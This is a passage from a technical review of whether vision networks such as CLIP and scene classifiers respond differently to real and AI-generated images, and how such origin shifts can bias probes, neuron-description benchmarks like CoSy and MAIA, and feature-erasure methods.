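Asperti tested whether file format caused the separation by saving every image as a PNG file, reloading it and comparing the features, which were identical. This rules out only an effect of the file type or its metadata. Asperti takes it to rule out compression too, but a PNG copy keeps any damage from earlier JPEG compression. The downsampling test is better evidence against compression, because shrinking an image removes much of the fine detail where JPEG damage is most concentrated. Compressing both collections to the same quality, as Grommelt and colleagues did for photographs, would directly test whether compression causes the separation.

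Unlike a generated painting, a reproduction of a human painting is a photograph of an object, so lighting, varnish, ageing and the photographer's colour correction all affect it. The museum's pictures use a narrower range of tones than the generated ones. On a scale from 0 to 255, the darkest red value in an image averages 20 for the museum's works and 6 for the generated ones, and the brightest blue value averages 201 against 230. Asperti tried several ways of normalising intensity and says that none substantially changed the arrangement of the features, but he gives no figures. Human and generated works also separate on AI-WikiArt, so one museum's photography is unlikely to be the cause, though the human works there are reproductions too. Asperti also says he can't fully rule out hidden watermarks in the generated images.

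Regenerating reproductions of human paintings through a diffusion model, as Cozzolino and colleagues did with photographs, would keep the subject and most of the camera's effects. If the regenerated versions moved along PC1 towards the generated paintings, differences in photography could not fully explain the separation.

Even if origin really does affect the features, that would not make PC1 an axis of CLIP's feature space in general. Asperti says explicitly that the components are specific to his collection of images. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers also makes PC1 more likely to separate them. If a share $p$ of the images is generated and $\delta$ is the difference between the group means, that difference contributes $p(1-p)|\delta|^2$ to the variance along $\delta$. With 5% generated images, the contribution is less than a fifth of what it is in an equal mixture.

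The other pictures in the pool matter just as much. *LiteEmbed* (2026) reports a principal component analysis of CLIP's features for 75 classes of dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. The first component mainly reflected differences between those broad categories. Content varies less in a pool of paintings, so the difference between human and generated work can more easily become one of the leading components.

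### The same analysis on photographs

Asperti leaves open whether photographs and their generated counterparts would separate in this way, and no one seems to have published the same analysis for them. The closest is a clustering experiment by Or and Azencot (2025) in *Unraveling Hidden Representations*. They reduced the number of dimensions in CLIP's features, then split each generator's test set into two clusters without labels, using k-means, an algorithm that groups images around their average features. They then used a classifier trained on 200 ProGAN examples to choose which cluster to call generated.

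| CLIP layer | GANs (%) | Other test sets (%) | All test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 59.1 | 74.6 | 68.7 |
| Middle | 93.0 | 91.2 | 91.9 |

At the final layer, accuracy was about 50% for BigGAN, CycleGAN and several others, so the clusters had little to do with origin. For a latent diffusion model, accuracy was 91% without guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt, and 49% with it. At the middle layer, accuracy reached 100% for both versions. Ojha and colleagues used most of these test sets, so differences in compression may have helped form some of the clusters.

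On photographs, then, origin does not reliably dominate the final-layer features, although linear probes can detect it there. This may be partly because photographs vary more in subject, which increases the variance within each group. Another possible reason is that generated images scatter outside the real cluster, as *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* reports for GenImage. If they lie on several sides of the cluster, the group means are close together and $|\delta|^2/4$ is small, even though most generated images are far from the real ones.

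## From a direction in feature space to the activation of one unit

The experiments so far, with or without labels, all describe an encoder's features as a whole. Finding out what a single unit responds to requires knowing how its activation changes. If a probe separates generated images from real ones, it takes five premises to conclude that the units respond to an image's origin.

1. A linear probe separates held-out generated and real images.
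2. The probe responds to origin, and not to something that merely accompanies it in the test images.
3. If the features differ along some direction, single units also differ, by enough to affect a measurement.
4. The coordinates that the probe reads are the units that the researcher wants to study.
5. The probe's direction also applies to the images used to test the units, even if they come from a different generator.

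Probes separate held-out generated images from real ones. The best evidence that they respond to an image's origin comes from photographs regenerated with their content kept, although that experiment covered only two versions of Stable Diffusion. The inference from a probe's direction to single units is weaker. A probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so if the average score differs between generated and real images, the average activation of at least one unit must differ too. But that difference could be tiny, and the probe doesn't show which units differ.

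### How well the best direction separates two groups

Let $\delta$ again be the difference between the two groups' mean features, generated minus real, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each group, assumed to be the same for both. A probe with weights $w$ gives the two groups average scores that differ by $w\cdot\delta$, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$. The separation in standard deviations is therefore

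$$d(w) = \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}.$$

It is largest for $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives less weight to directions in which images vary a lot for other reasons. This is the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds. The separation $D$ along it satisfies

$$D^2 = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

If the features in each group follow a normal distribution, $D$ also determines the AUC. Take one generated and one real image at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of $D$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, because both scores vary. The generated image scores higher whenever this difference is positive, so

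$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.99 requires $D = 3.29$.

Reading a single unit $j$ is the same as using a probe with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. Its separation is $d_j = \delta_j/\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}}$, which is the unit's origin shift if the images have matched content. $D$ is the separation along the best direction, so $|d_j|$ can't exceed it. A small $D$ would therefore guarantee small shifts in every unit, but $D$ can be large even when every unit's shift is small. A fitted probe can miss the best direction, as Cai and colleagues found with Perception Encoder, so a small separation from a fitted probe doesn't guarantee small shifts.

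### Small, large and opposite shifts

Three invented cases show how little the AUC reveals about single units.

| Arrangement | Shift of each affected unit (standard deviations) | AUC of one such unit | AUC of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 independent units, all shifted equally | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 768 independent units, only ten shifted | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Two units correlated at 0.98, shifted in opposite directions | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

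For independent units, $D^2$ is the sum of the squared shifts. A $D$ of 3.29 spread evenly over 768 units gives each a shift of $3.29/\sqrt{768} = 0.12$, while the same $D$ spread evenly over only ten units gives each a shift of $3.29/\sqrt{10} = 1.04$. A conventional 5% significance test would need about 1,100 images of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller shift, but only about 15 of each to detect the larger one.

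In the third case, the two units nearly always rise and fall together, so the difference between their activations has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The opposite shifts change this difference by 0.6, or three standard deviations, which a probe detects easily. If both units shifted by 0.3 in the same direction, the best probe would have an AUC of only 0.58.

Correlated units also make a probe's weights a poor guide to which units differ between generated and real images. Suppose that only the first of the two units shifts by 0.3 and the second does not shift. The best probe then gives them weights in the ratio of 1 to −0.98, because subtracting the second unit removes most of the variation they share. The second unit gets nearly as much weight as the first, although its average activation is the same for generated and real images.

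More generally, one can replace the features $f$ with $Af$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, so that the new units are mixtures of the old ones. The mean difference becomes $A\delta$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$. $A$ cancels out of $D^2$, so the best probe performs exactly as before, but the shifts of the individual units can be very different. For independent units with equal variance, a rotation can turn the case with ten shifted units into the one where all 768 shift slightly.

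The units' mean squared shift, in standard deviations and weighted by each unit's variance, is $|\delta|^2/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the units' variances. Researchers can calculate it from the features they use for a probe. Asperti separated generated paintings from real ones without labels, which suggests that this average is not negligible for art. The average doesn't show whether a few units shift a lot or many shift a little. A probe can succeed whether individual units shift negligibly or by several standard deviations, so researchers have to measure the units themselves.

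### Coordinates of the embedding and neurons inside the network

Most probes on CLIP read its final embedding or the layer just before it. The coordinates of the final embedding are units in the sense used here. CLIP's loss depends only on the inner products between image and text vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together, so the loss does not encourage any single coordinate to have a meaning of its own.

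A neuron inside the network is different. It applies a nonlinear function $g$ to a weighted sum of its inputs,

$$a_j = g(u_j\cdot f + c_j),$$

so rotating the neurons' activations would change what the network computes. Researchers who describe what units respond to often study neurons of this kind.

The neuron's weighted sum is a linear readout of the features, with separation $d(u_j)$. Suppose the features vary equally in all 768 directions and $D$ is 3.29. The sum then shifts by 3.29 standard deviations if the neuron's weights point exactly along $\delta$, but typically by about 0.12 if they point in a random direction. The function $g$ can remove even a large shift. If $g$ outputs zero for any negative sum, as is common, a neuron whose sum is negative for both versions of an image outputs zero for both.

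There may also be no single neuron devoted to whether an image is real or generated. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by assigning properties to directions that don't line up with single neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), directions found by a sparse autoencoder were more interpretable than single neurons on the paper's measure, which gives some support for looking at directions when studying images.

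The choice of coordinates also affects probes a little. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* compares CLIP's 1,024 features before the final projection with the 768 after it. The test images come from SynthCLIC, a collection of photographs and images that four recent generators made from the photographs' captions. The probe's AUC was 0.921 before the projection and 0.893 after it. The projection reduces the number of dimensions, so it isn't invertible and can lose information about an image's origin.

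The same study measured shifts in the final embedding along 168 directions defined by text. Each direction is the difference between the vectors for two opposite phrases, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". Across 1,712 pairs of photographs and generated counterparts, the embeddings of the generated images shifted towards clean low-light rendering by 0.90 and clean framing by 0.83, and away from a documentary look by 0.69. The largest shift the study highlights is 1.03, towards the streaked background of a panning shot.

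Each of these numbers is the average change within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those changes, so it is not an origin shift as defined here. That standard deviation can be much smaller than the ordinary variation between images. For example, if the scores of a photograph and its counterpart had a correlation of 0.8, a paired value of 1.03 would correspond to about 0.65 ordinary standard deviations. The reported numbers are also among the largest of 168 values. Still, scores along some directions in CLIP's final embedding evidently change a good deal, though how much the embedding's individual coordinates change is still an open question.

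### One origin direction or several

If all generators moved features in the same direction, a unit's shift for one generator would help predict its shift for another. The ProGAN probe of Ojha and colleagues ranked images from several diffusion models well, which suggests that the generators' directions share some component but doesn't show that they are identical.

Suppose that two generators, $g$ and $h$, have best probes with weights $w_g$ and $w_h$. One can compare the probes by

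$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_g,w_h) = \frac{w_g^{\top}\Sigma\, w_h}{\sqrt{w_g^{\top}\Sigma\, w_g}\,\sqrt{w_h^{\top}\Sigma\, w_h}},$$

which is the correlation between their scores on images that vary according to $\Sigma$. The ordinary cosine between weight vectors can mislead, because large weights on directions with little variation hardly affect the scores. When the two generators share the same real images and the same covariance, the probe for $g$ separates the images of $h$ by $\cos_{\Sigma}(w_g,w_h)\,D_h$ standard deviations. If $D_h$ is 3.29 and the correlation is 0.5, the AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.88. A probe can therefore transfer well even when half of the picture is missing from its direction, in the sense that its scores correlate at only 0.5 with those of the best probe. A negative correlation would reverse the ranking.

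*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* reports this comparison for probes fitted to three collections. CNNSpot has ProGAN images for training and images from mostly older generators for testing. SynthBuster+ adds four newer generators to the nine in Synthbuster, and SynthCLIC uses only those four. The correlation was −0.207 between the SynthCLIC and CNNSpot probes, 0.311 between SynthCLIC and SynthBuster+, and 0.353 between CNNSpot and SynthBuster+. Repeated fits to SynthCLIC agreed at 0.989, but those probes used the features before the projection.

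The table shows how well each probe ranked images from the three collections, as average precision averaged over generators.

| Images used for fitting | Tested on SynthCLIC | Tested on SynthBuster+ | Tested on CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The SynthCLIC probe tended to rank CNNSpot's real images above its generated ones. Its average precision was below 0.5 on 18 of the 21 test sets, although it reached 0.74 on CRN. The probe fitted to all three collections did well on each. A single direction can therefore separate real from generated images for both old and new generators, with a loss of 2 to 8 points, even though fitting a probe to just one collection doesn't produce that direction.

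The real photographs also differ between collections, so we can't attribute the low correlations to the generators alone. The CNNSpot probe's average precision on FLUX.1-dev images was 0.47 with real images from SynthCLIC and 0.32 with real images from SynthBuster+. According to the study, CNNSpot's classes are also so easy to separate that many directions fit them almost equally well.

A cleaner comparison would fit one probe per generator, using the same photographs and captions each time and processing all images identically. Correlations near 1 between the probes would mean that the generators share one origin direction, and correlations near 0 would mean that each has its own. Intermediate values would suggest a shared component plus differences specific to each generator. SynthCLIC's four generators would allow this comparison, but the published one pools them.

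If generated images scatter around a cluster of real ones, as *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* reports for CLIP, the two groups have different covariances and the formula for AUC no longer holds. A unit's activation could also become more variable without changing on average. Suppose its mean is the same for both kinds of image, but its standard deviation is 1.5 times as large for generated ones. Its origin shift is then zero and its AUC is 0.5. But its activation is more than three real-image standard deviations above the mean for about 2.3% of generated images, compared with 0.13% of real ones. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would see mostly generated ones.

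The only evidence for this scatter is a t-SNE plot. Even if generated images do scatter widely, their mean could have moved, so a shared direction could still exist. Studies that measure units with generated images should therefore report the spread of activations as well as the mean, and use more than one generator.

### Neurons in two scene classifiers

Direct measurements of single units are hard to find. *FakeSpotter* (2019) detected AI-made faces using neuron activations from each layer of a face-recognition network, but it combined them in a classifier, so its success doesn't show whether single neurons respond differently to real and generated faces. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) compared the neurons one by one.

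They trained InceptionV3 to recognise scenes in the SUN2012 collection and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in its last dense layer. For each of 793 photographs, they generated two counterparts. Stable Diffusion XL made one from a prompt naming the scene and the annotated objects. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made the other from the photograph itself and a similar prompt, keeping most of the layout. They also compressed or blurred the photographs as controls.

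They had also labelled some neurons with concepts such as "bidet" or "car" and compared these neurons' activations on images annotated with a matching object. The last two columns of the table cover these comparisons and leave out cases where either activation was zero.

| Altered or generated version | Neurons with a lower mean than on photographs (of 64) | Labelled neurons more active on the photograph (% of cases) | Mean drop in labelled neurons |
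|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from text | 42 | 65.7 | 0.74 |
| Generated from the photograph | 53 | 74.0 | 1.20 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 12 | 47.8 | −0.07 |
| Mild blur | 22 | 50.8 | 0.03 |
| Medium blur | 37 | 57.1 | 0.19 |

Compression and mild blur evidently don't explain the lower activations on generated images, and medium blur explains only part of the difference. The study counts a neuron as affected if its mean activation drops at all, even by 0.003, so about half of the neurons, or 32, would be counted by chance if generation had no effect. The count of 53 for images generated from photographs is well above that, but Sen Sarma and colleagues note that some of those images, especially ones from low-resolution photographs, were visibly distorted.

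They repeated the test with a ResNet50V2 network and 1,370 photographs from another collection, ADE20K. With Stable Diffusion, 38 neurons had a lower mean activation on images generated from text, and 37 did on images generated from photographs. With FLUX.1-dev, the counts were 34 and 31, so there was no general tendency towards weaker activation. Individual neurons could still shift considerably, and the mean activation of one fell by 0.69. The published lists cover only neurons whose activation fell, although a rise would bias a measurement just as much.

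In this second setup, labelled neurons were more active on the photograph than on the generated image in 71.8% of cases when Stable Diffusion generated the image from text, and in 53.6% when it started from the photograph. For FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 69.2% and 57.2%. Starting from the photograph kept its layout and removed most of the effect, so much of the drop for images generated from text may come from differences in content. For example, a generated room can include every listed object but show the bidet smaller or partly hidden.

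Some of the study's most striking results come from tests whose design favours real images. In one test, the researchers selected neurons whose activation on a photograph was at least 80% of their maximum across all photographs. Counterparts generated from text activated these neurons less than the photograph did in 95.9% of cases. But neurons selected for their extreme activation on one image will usually activate less on almost any other image. Even a compressed copy of the same photograph activated them less in 67.7% of cases. In another test, the researchers counted how many of the neurons strongly activated by a photograph were also strongly activated by its counterpart. The counterpart could never have the higher count, so the real image had the higher count in every comparison that wasn't a tie. The cases selected by annotated objects avoid this bias.

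Sen Sarma and colleagues report drops in raw activation, not in standard deviations, so we can't compare them directly with the worked cases. For a rough scale, we can use the gap between a neuron's mean activation on pictures retrieved for its label and its mean on other pictures. The "shower curtain" neuron averaged 4.08 on pictures for its label and 1.06 on others. Its mean fell by 0.59 on images generated from text, about a fifth of the gap. The "car" neuron averaged 1.86 on pictures for its label and 1.37 on others. Its mean fell by 0.50 on images generated from photographs, about the whole gap. The averages come from different sets of pictures, but they show that a drop of similar size can matter much more for a weakly selective neuron.

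These are small classifiers trained on scenes, so the results may not carry over to CLIP or DINOv3. The researchers also did not fit a probe to the same 64 neurons, which would have shown how a known AUC divides among single neurons.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

If networks store properties in directions that don't match neurons, one can measure those directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (unrelated to the autoencoder in an image generator) learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few of them. Each direction's activation is its strength in that combination.

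Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on DINOv2 features. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, used four generators to make counterparts from the captions, and compared each direction's mean activation on the real and generated images. They passed the difference through the logistic function, so 0.5 means no difference. They call a direction suppressed if the result is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference in mean activation of about 2.2 either way.

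All four generators had directions at both extremes, with a longer tail on the suppressed side. The differences for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but at only 0.41 with those for PixArt and 0.46 with those for Kandinsky. Results from one generator therefore predict results from a closely related one well, but only moderately predict results from others. Rarely active directions tended to differ most, though their means are less certain because they depend on fewer images.

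Bohacek and colleagues interpret these differences as content that generators omit or overproduce. For example, all four generators failed to reproduce the plain white areas of documents and exaggerated the shadows under animals. This interpretation is plausible, but a direction for white paper could have a lower mean either because generated documents contain less white paper or because the direction responds more weakly to generated white paper. Only the weaker response would be an origin shift. Applying the same sparse autoencoder to photographs and their regenerated versions would help distinguish these explanations, because the white paper would be present in both versions.

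## Testing neuron descriptions with generated images

Software can now write a short description of what a unit responds to, such as "dog fur" or "striped fabric". Many descriptions have no labelled set of photographs to check them against, so researchers often generate test images from the description. If the unit's activation also depends on whether an image is generated, this test can give a wrong result. The size of the error depends on which images serve as the comparison.

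### Generated images against real controls

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind. The test inserts the description into a prompt, usually "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept, and generates 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL. It then compares the unit's activation on these generated images with its activation on a control set of real photographs. The controls come from the validation images of the network's training dataset, which is either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes.

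Kopf and colleagues score a description in two ways. One is the AUC of the unit's activation for telling the generated images from the controls. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD),

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\bar a$ is a mean activation and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation across the controls. The benchmark remains in use. *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer method for describing units, explains the same procedure with the same real controls.

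Suppose a unit does not respond to the concept, but its activation is 0.4 standard deviations higher on generated images than on real ones. If activations are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC with real controls is $\Phi(0.4/\sqrt2) = 0.61$, by the same formula as for a probe. If the controls are also generated, both sets have the same mean and the AUC is 0.50.

An AUC of 0.61 could easily be mistaken for a weak response to the concept. With 50 generated images and a much larger set of controls, the standard error of the mean difference is about $1/\sqrt{50} = 0.14$ standard deviations. The shift is 2.8 times this standard error, so about four in five such units would be significant in a conventional test at the 5% level.

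The 0.4 is assumed, but the AUC of a good probe is compatible with shifts of this size. The table shows how such a shift would change the AUC for units that respond to the concept with different strengths.

| Response to the concept (standard deviations) | AUC, shift of −0.4 | AUC, no shift | AUC, shift of +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

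The shift hardly matters for a strongly selective unit. For a weakly selective one, an upward shift makes the description look better than it is, and a downward shift can hide a real response.

### CoSy's checks on the generated images

Kopf and colleagues first used CLIP's features to check how closely generated images resemble photographs across 50 ImageNet classes. With the best prompt, a generated image and a photograph of the same class had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Two generated images of the same class had an average similarity of 0.89, so 50 generated images may cover only a narrow version of the concept.

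They then measured the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where each neuron's correct description is the name of its class. The median activation was slightly higher on generated images of the class than on photographs of it. They call the difference small because it is within one standard deviation of zero. But that standard deviation measures the spread across classes, not how precisely they measured the median, and a shift of half a standard deviation would also meet this criterion. The prompt also asks for close-ups, which may activate a class neuron more than ordinary photographs do, whether the close-ups are generated or real.

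Their test with random descriptions is better evidence that the bias is small. They scored the same output neurons on generated images of randomly chosen classes, again with real images as the controls. If generated images raised activations in general, these scores would be above 0.5.

| Network | AUC, correct class | AUC, random class | MAD, random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
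| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

When they repeated the test without the neuron's own class, the random descriptions had a mean AUC between 0.49 and 0.52. So the average shift across output neurons is well below 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

Shifts of opposite sign could still cancel out in the average. The AUC for random classes varied between neurons with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.24. Much of this variation must come from image content, since a picture of a wolf will activate a husky neuron more than a picture of a teapot will. Scoring each neuron on generated images of all 1,000 classes would average out the effect of content and leave an estimate of that neuron's shift.

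Both checks also cover only output neurons. Training rewards these for responding to the class and ignoring everything else, so they may be less sensitive than inner units to whether an image is real or generated. Most of the CoSy benchmark concerns inner units, for which nobody knows the correct description.

### Generated images against each other

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) present MAIA, a system that uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to run experiments on a unit and then describe it. To evaluate the description, other language models write and select seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated, neutral images. DALL-E 3 generates both sets of images, and the evaluation compares the unit's mean activations on the two sets.

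Let $c$ be the difference in a unit's mean activation between photographs with and without the concept. Let $o$ be the unit's origin shift on images without the concept, and $i$ the additional shift on images with it. CoSy compares generated images of the concept with photographs of other things, so it measures $c + o + i$. MAIA's evaluation compares generated images of the concept with generated images of other things, so it measures $c + i$. The table gives three invented cases in standard deviations.

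| Unit | $c$ | $o$ | $i$ | CoSy's difference | MAIA's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the concept, constant shift | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Selective, constant shift | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Selective, weaker response to generated versions | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Using only generated images cancels a shift in activation that is the same for every concept, but not one that varies by concept. For example, if a unit responds to the fine texture of fur and the generator renders fur too smoothly, generated dogs would activate the unit less than real dogs do, while generated buses would activate it as little as real buses do.

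The network's nonlinearity can also turn a constant shift into one that depends on the concept. Suppose a neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and generation adds 0.4 to this sum for every image. If the sum is −2 for a photograph of a bus, the neuron outputs zero for both the real and the generated bus. If the sum is 1 for a photograph of a dog, the output rises from 1 to 1.4 for the generated dog. Neutral images would show no shift, so generated controls could not correct for the shift in the dog images.

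While looking for a description, MAIA also uses both real and generated images. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, generate new images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and edit images with another diffusion model, InstructPix2Pix. If a generated image activates the unit less than those photographs do, MAIA might wrongly reject a correct description. Part of the gap would arise because the photographs were chosen for activating the unit most.

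Editing a photograph with a diffusion model changes its origin as well as its content. If MAIA removes a bowtie this way and the unit's activation falls, the diffusion model might have caused part of the drop. A fairer comparison would use a second edit of the same photograph that keeps the bowtie and changes something irrelevant.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still worked with only the real photographs or only generated images, but not as well as with both. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL-E 3 improved the results. This may be because DALL-E 3 follows prompts better, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes left out or added objects. But DALL-E 3 also generated the evaluation images, so MAIA may have benefited from exploring the unit with the same generator.

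Later agents use the same mix of tools. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's code and gives its agent generated images, edited images and real photographs that produce high activations. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives its version of MAIA the same three sources and tells it to prefer small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time. With so few images, chance differences in content may matter more than an origin shift of 0.4.

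### Optimized images and search rankings

Two related experiments show that networks can process artificial images differently from real ones with the same content. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) studied feature visualizations, which are images meant to show what a unit detects. To make one, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation.

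One study made visualizations for the output units of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and compared the activations they caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. Similarity was scaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0. In those layers, a visualization of a cat unit and a photograph of a cat caused activations about as different as those caused by photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. Similarity rose only in the last third.

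The same paper shows that a unit could, in principle, respond to unrelated things in photographs and visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to the network, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather-detecting unit for photographs and that of a doughnut-detecting unit for visualizations. Feature visualization therefore shows a doughnut, even though the circuit's output responds to feathers in photographs. When they did this for all the output units, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

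They built this circuit deliberately, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one. Optimized images also look far less like photographs than text-to-image outputs do, and they activate units much more strongly. But researchers could apply the layer-by-layer comparison to ordinary generated images, where it would reveal large differences in hidden layers but could miss a moderate shift in a single unit.

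Experiments on image search are closer to CoSy's setup because they use ordinary generated images. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) took photographs from Flickr30k and COCO, which have five captions per photograph. They used a language model to merge each photograph's captions, generated several images from the merged caption with Stable Diffusion XL, and kept the image closest to the photograph in CLIP features. They then had retrieval models search the real and generated images together. The table gives the share of captions for which the matching photograph, or its generated counterpart, came first.

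| Retrieval model | Flickr30k, real (%) | Flickr30k, generated (%) | COCO, real (%) | COCO, generated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 20.5 | 44.1 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 |

FLAVA strongly favours generated images, ALIGN and ViLT favour them slightly, and BEIT-3 has almost no bias. Better content is unlikely to explain this bias, because on Flickr30k human judges found the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of cases, the generated image in 14%, and both equally relevant in the rest.

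In FLAVA, ALIGN and BEIT-3, the score is an inner product between a caption's vector and an image's vector, so it is a linear readout of the image features, much like a neuron's weighted sum. When Xu and colleagues searched real and generated images separately, FLAVA did about equally well on both. A roughly constant shift in the scores would produce this result, because it changes the ranking only when real and generated images are ranked together. CoSy also compares the two kinds of image, because its controls are real.

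The differences between the four models also matter for measuring units. All four received the same images, so the size of a shift depends on the network as well as the generator. Training data can affect it too. Xu and colleagues trained another retrieval model, VSE, and found that its preference for generated images grew as they replaced more of its training photographs with generated versions. Encoders pretrained on recent web images could therefore have different shifts from older encoders.

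They also tried to isolate the cause. They retrained VSE to lower the scores of generated images, recorded how this changed the images' vectors, and added the opposite change to the vectors of photographs in the original model. This reversed the preference, from about 10% in favour of generated images to about 18% in favour of photographs on one of their ranking measures. The changes were similar for images with very different content, which suggests a common direction. But because the retraining was meant to lower scores, the opposite change would probably raise the score of any image, so the reversal does not prove that this direction is what distinguishes generated images from real ones.

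### Controls and their assumptions

Each of the available controls removes some kinds of bias and leaves others.

| Control | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Compare generated images of the concept with other generated images | The shift is the same with and without the concept |
| Measure real and generated images, each with and without the concept | Within each pair, the images have comparable content apart from the concept |
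| Regenerate photographs with their content kept | Regeneration changes activations as ordinary generation does |
| Repeat the test with several generators | The generators do not share the same shift |
| Erase the origin direction from the features | The direction contains little information about the concept |

Generated controls are the easiest to get, because a CoSy experiment already contains them. If it tests 50 descriptions with 50 images each, the controls for any one description are the 2,450 images generated for the other 49, which come from the same generator and prompt template. Some of these images may show related concepts and would have to be removed.

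The two-by-two design, which uses real and generated images both with and without the concept, is the only one in the table that measures $c$, $o$ and $i$ separately. It needs more images because estimating $i$ means subtracting one difference from another. An 80% chance of detecting a concept-dependent shift of 0.4 standard deviations at the 5% significance level requires about 200 images in each of the four groups, compared with about 100 in each of two groups for a constant shift of the same size.

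The design also requires photographs of the concept, and CoSy generates images because such photographs are often missing. Researchers could use the design on concepts that have labels, such as ImageNet classes, and estimate the error for other concepts from the results, assuming that labelled concepts are typical.

Testing with regenerated photographs, like those Cozzolino and colleagues made, takes fewer images because each one can be compared with its original. If a unit's activations on the two versions correlate at 0.9, about 12 pairs are enough to detect a shift of 0.4. Using photographs with and without the concept would also show whether the shift depends on the concept. The main uncertainty is whether a photograph regenerated with weak guidance affects a unit the same way as an image generated from a prompt alone.

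Using several generators can reveal a shift that belongs to one of them. If a description scores well with one generator and poorly with another, the score depends on more than the concept. Similar scores are weaker evidence that it depends only on the concept, because a probe fitted to one generator often works on others, so the generators may share part of their shift. Kopf and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL with Stable Cascade, but only on how closely their images resembled photographs. They also repeated their test with ten random seeds and got nearly identical scores, but changing the seed can't reveal an origin shift because the images are still generated.

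### Erasing the origin direction

A more ambitious approach removes the difference between real and generated images from the features before measuring anything. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of image, removes the component of the features along its weights, and repeats until no linear classifier can separate them. Each round removes another dimension and any information about content that lies along it.

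*LEACE* (2023) presents a method that changes the features as little as possible while making the two groups' means equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its general formula. For two groups it reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean of the features, and $\delta$, $\Sigma$ and the best probe's weights $w$ are the same as before. The method reads an image's score on that probe and subtracts the corresponding multiple of $\delta$.

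Afterwards, every unit in the layer has the same mean for real and generated images in the fitting set, so the average origin shift on that set is zero. The means may still differ on new images. Units in later layers may also respond to origin, because they can pick up nonlinear differences that remain when the means are equal.

The erasure can also change a unit's response to the concept. If images of the concept score higher on the probe than other images of the same origin, the method subtracts more of $\delta$ from them. For example, if the concept raises the probe's score by a quarter as much as generation does, a unit with an origin shift of 0.4 will respond 0.1 less to the concept.

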